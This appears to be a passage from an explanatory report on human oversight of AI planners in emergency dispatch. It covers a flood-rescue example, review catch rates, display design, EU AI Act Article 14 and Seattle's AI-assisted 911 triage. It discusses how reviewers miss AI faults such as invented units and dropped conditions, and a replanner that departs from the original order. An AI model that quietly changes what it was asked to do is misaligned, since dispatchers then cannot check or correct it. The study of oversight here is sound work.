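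After refusing a step, the system can return its reasons to the model and request a new plan, as in the repair loops described earlier. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), software does this when none of the model's proposed movements is feasible, and the model then revises them. Replanning this way doesn't require a dispatcher, but the new plan can depart from the original request. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of office software agents, describes an agent that failed to update an existing record and created a new one instead. Similarly, a flood planner that can't send boat 1 to the man on the roof might send it to Mill Lane, where people are also waiting. The gate would therefore still need the dispatcher's original order to check the new plan against.

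## Human dispatchers as a check, and the rules that require one

Many of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person. That person can stop a faulty plan only if they can detect the fault from the information they have.

### What a dispatcher can see

In the flood example, the dispatcher ordered boats 1 and 2 to go to Mill Lane and the school at the same time. Here are the first steps of three faulty plans, as a dispatcher might see them on a screen.

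| Plan on the screen | What is wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 go(boat 1, Mill Lane), 14:00 go(boat 3, school) | The town has no boat 3 | Knowing the fleet |
| 14:00 go(boat 1, Mill Lane), 14:30 go(boat 2, school) | The planner has dropped "at the same time" | The original order, next to the plan |
| 14:00 go(boat 1, Mill Lane), 14:00 go(boat 2, school) | Boat 2's engine failed at 13:50, but the system still lists it as ready | Live data from the boat |

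Dispatchers can most easily notice a hallucinated boat in a town that has only two boats. In a city with 200 vehicles, few dispatchers would know that unit 147 does not exist, and software can check this faster than they can.

The second plan looks reasonable on its own. The dispatcher who typed the order may remember the missing condition, but a colleague who takes over at the end of a shift has only the plan. The third plan is identical to a correct one, so reading it more carefully doesn't help, but radioing the crew of boat 2 would.

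Dispatchers can also notice dangers that no automated check covers. Someone who has worked in the town for twenty years may know how an open canal gate affects the shelter at Hill Street. It therefore makes sense to let software check the names, so that the dispatcher can concentrate on what the order means and on hazards that no rule covers.

### Review under time pressure

For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance workers (16 emergency medical technicians and 9 paramedics) about how they use technology and what they would expect from AI. The interviews, held in June and July 2025, lasted 22 to 63 minutes.

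Nineteen of the 25 participants worried about accuracy and hallucinations. Fifteen expected AI to add to their mental load or disrupt their attention, and nine feared that staff would rely on it too much and lose their skills. Four thought it might take too long to use, especially if they had to check its output against another source. Nine also raised the question of liability. One paramedic said that if the AI was wrong, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable".

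The interviews were about imagined AI systems, and none of the participants was interviewed as a dispatcher. They show what experienced and less experienced crews expect, but they don't measure how many faulty plans a reviewer would miss.

Hou and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence of how people behave. In one, paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. No AI was involved, but the result suggests that a dispatcher under stress would cope better with a short list of fixed questions than with a general "Does this plan look right?"

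Other experiments they cite found that people followed an AI's suggestions more when they had little time to look at the situation first, and less blindly when they had enough time to think afterwards. Research on partly automated driving also suggests that people who only monitor a system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. None of this work took place in a dispatch centre, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The findings are still worrying, because a dispatcher in a flood has little time either before or after the plan appears.

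### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a dispatch centre gets 200 plans a day from its planner and 5% of them, or ten, are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty plans, two still get through every day. These numbers, like the others in this part, are illustrative.

A slower review would catch more faulty plans, but it delays every plan. If a 30-second look catches 60% of the faulty plans and a two-minute comparison with the order catches 80%, the longer review stops two more faulty plans a day. It also adds 90 seconds to each of the day's 200 plans, or five hours in total, which is 150 minutes of delay for each extra fault caught. That is more time than the longer review saves if a typical fault sends an ambulance on a ten-minute detour, but the delay is probably worth it if a typical fault leaves three people in a flooded school.

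The 80% also depends on which faults reach the reviewers. Suppose six of the ten faulty plans name a boat that doesn't exist and four have dropped a condition, and the reviewers catch all six of the first kind but only two of the second. The centre then adds a lookup that removes invented boats before review. This saves the reviewers some work, but they still catch only two of the remaining four faults, so their catch rate falls to 50% and two faults a day get through, as before. A manager who still assumed 80% would expect fewer than one.

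A more reliable planner might not reduce the number of faulty plans that dispatchers approve if they stop reading the plans. With a fault rate of 1%, the centre would get two faulty plans a day. If the dispatchers had come to approve everything by then, both would pass, the same number as before the planner improved.

So a centre needs to keep measuring how often its dispatchers catch each kind of fault. It could do this in training exercises, by mixing plans with known faults into ordinary ones and counting how many of the faulty plans the dispatchers stop.

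### Designing the review

The simplest improvement is to show the dispatcher's own words beside the plan, condition by condition. For the second plan in the first table, the display might look like this:

| Condition in the order | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| Boats 1 and 2 | Uses both |
| At the same time | **Boat 2 leaves 30 minutes after boat 1** |
| Everyone to Hill Street | 13 of 13 people |
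| Keep off River Road | **Unknown, because the plan contains no routes** |

A dispatcher can read this in a few seconds, and two of the four lines need attention. The left-hand column is the weak point, because a language model that writes it may leave out the same condition that is missing from the plan. The software should therefore keep the full order on the screen and highlight any words that no line covers. If the plan changes, the display should still start from the original order.

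Another option is to ask the dispatcher to confirm only the steps that can't be undone. At ten seconds each, confirming all twelve steps of the flood plan would take two minutes. Confirming only open(gate) would take ten seconds, and the dispatcher would be more likely to think about it. But which steps can be undone depends on the situation, since even an ordinary trip can be impossible to reverse when the water is rising.

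Confirming individual steps also misses omissions. If the plan never goes back for the last three people at the school, the dispatcher has no step to confirm. A centre would need to compare the whole plan with the order and separately confirm each step that can't be undone.

Hou and colleagues propose matching the AI's behaviour to the seriousness of the call. In a cardiac arrest it would only collect data and make no suggestions that need evaluation, while in minor cases it could make suggestions freely. They also recommend single-tap confirmation and default values that the user only has to correct. The researchers based these proposals on the interviews and have not yet tested them. The single tap saves time, but it makes approving a plan easier than reading it, so it seems a poor choice for the most important steps.

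With a dispatch planner, the rule about serious calls would require people to send the units themselves in the worst cases, as they would also have to whenever the planner fails, loses its connection or takes too long. Several of the ambulance workers said that people under pressure perform only as well as they have been trained. Dispatchers who had spent a year approving plans might be slow at writing them, so they would need regular practice without the planner. If a dispatcher doesn't respond to a request for approval, the system should alert someone else, because treating silence as approval would remove the check when the room is busiest.

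The model can also check the human's work. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a person handles each 911 call while an AI assistant called Cora listens and ticks off the information the person has collected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. A dispatch system could work the same way, with the model pointing out conditions that seem to be missing from the dispatcher's plan. Writing the plans would keep the dispatcher in practice. A wrong tick could still mislead the dispatcher, and the county's account doesn't include an error rate.

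### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists many of them. Point 5(d), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), covers AI systems intended to do any of the following:

- evaluate and classify emergency calls
- dispatch police, firefighters, medical aid or other emergency first response services, or set priorities for dispatching them
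- triage patients in emergency healthcare.

A planner that sends rescue boats would clearly be on this list. A system that only classifies calls and leaves the decision to a person would generally be on it too, although the Act makes exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. It is less clear whether a transcription tool would be included. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on emergency calls and dispatch, and the final version may settle some of these cases.

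Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

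Article 14 requires more than an "approve" button on the screen. If the planner drops "at the same time" from an order and the screen doesn't show the original, the dispatcher can override the plan but has no reason to. That seems unlikely to count as effective oversight. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or review time, or require a person to approve every dispatch, so a centre that let two faulty plans through each day would not necessarily be breaking it.

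The duty doesn't apply to dispatch systems yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Older guides for emergency services, such as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, still give 2026. The new date won't bind every system at once, because the Act has a grace period. The Omnibus clarifies the scope of that period, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

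### Advice from a former US dispatcher

An opinion article in Police1, a news site for police, recommends how 911 centres should handle alerts from chatbots that detect a user in danger, though it has no official standing. The writer, a former dispatcher who has also helped US agencies introduce new technology, argues that the alerts should arrive as data and that supervisors should decide whether to turn them into calls for service. Each alert would have to state its source, time, location, contact details and a confidence score.

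The time would be useful on a dispatch plan too. If the third plan in the first table had shown "boat 2: ready, last report 13:20", the dispatcher would have had a reason to radio the crew. A confidence score is less helpful, because it can be very high even when the plan relies on an old record.

### Seattle: AI on live medical calls

Seattle's Fire Department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since December 2023. According to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, software from Corti, a Danish company, monitors every medical call. When it detects one that seems suitable for a nurse-staffed advice line in Texas, it sends the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call, and the department says it doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring the message.

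The system's only output is a suggestion to transfer the call, so Seattle offers no evidence on how well people review a plan with several steps. It does show what can happen when an agency relies on human review without measuring it.

A wrong transfer can have serious consequences. Ambulances ordered by the nurses are exempt from the city's time standards, and the city doesn't track how long they take. In 2022, dispatchers transferred a woman to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead in her home. The live AI prompts played no part in her case because they began more than a year later, but they now steer more callers towards the same line.

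The department credits the prompts with a 32% increase in transfers; an earlier Corti news release put it at 50%. Neither number shows whether the right people were transferred. The additional callers might all have had minor problems, or several might have needed an ambulance immediately. The department also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. Its medical director said in 2025 that this had not happened, but also that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should extend it to more serious calls.

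In May 2026, the department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the University of Washington was evaluating the program by the time of a council hearing in September. The fire chief stressed at the hearing that the decision "still rests with the dispatcher", and a council member welcomed this. The chief's statement describes who has authority, but it doesn't show how often dispatchers reject a bad suggestion or whether they have enough information to recognise one.

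The city could have asked such questions earlier through its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city has reviewed the department's ordinary dispatch software under surveillance rules. According to Garcia (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, that software recommends which types of unit to send. But as of June 2026, nobody had assessed under the ordinance the AI that listens to callers.

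In 2019, a city technology officer warned in a memo that AI on medical calls could be biased, and recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations apparently had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

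The department has designed the review much more carefully in a newer, less risky project. Since August 2026, it has been testing another Corti product that helps ambulance crews write their notes. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the steps. The software transcribes the conversation with the patient, and a crew member corrects the transcript before a language model extracts the medical details. The crew member then checks those details and copies them into the patient's record by hand. Patients hear about the software beforehand and can refuse it.

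The crew member is well placed to find errors because they heard the patient and took their own notes. Correcting the transcript first also keeps a misheard word from reaching the language model. A dispatcher who gets a transfer prompt has heard the caller too, but doesn't find out what the nurse later learns or how long the ambulance takes, so they may never know that a transfer was a mistake.

Seattle could have tested the prompts without risk to callers. The department was already using Corti's AI to check completed calls before it turned on the live messages. It could have used the software to identify which of those callers the AI would have transferred, then compared the results with what the patients turned out to need, separately for callers with different accents and disabilities. A second test could have played recorded calls to dispatchers and measured how many of the AI's wrong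 suggestions they rejected.
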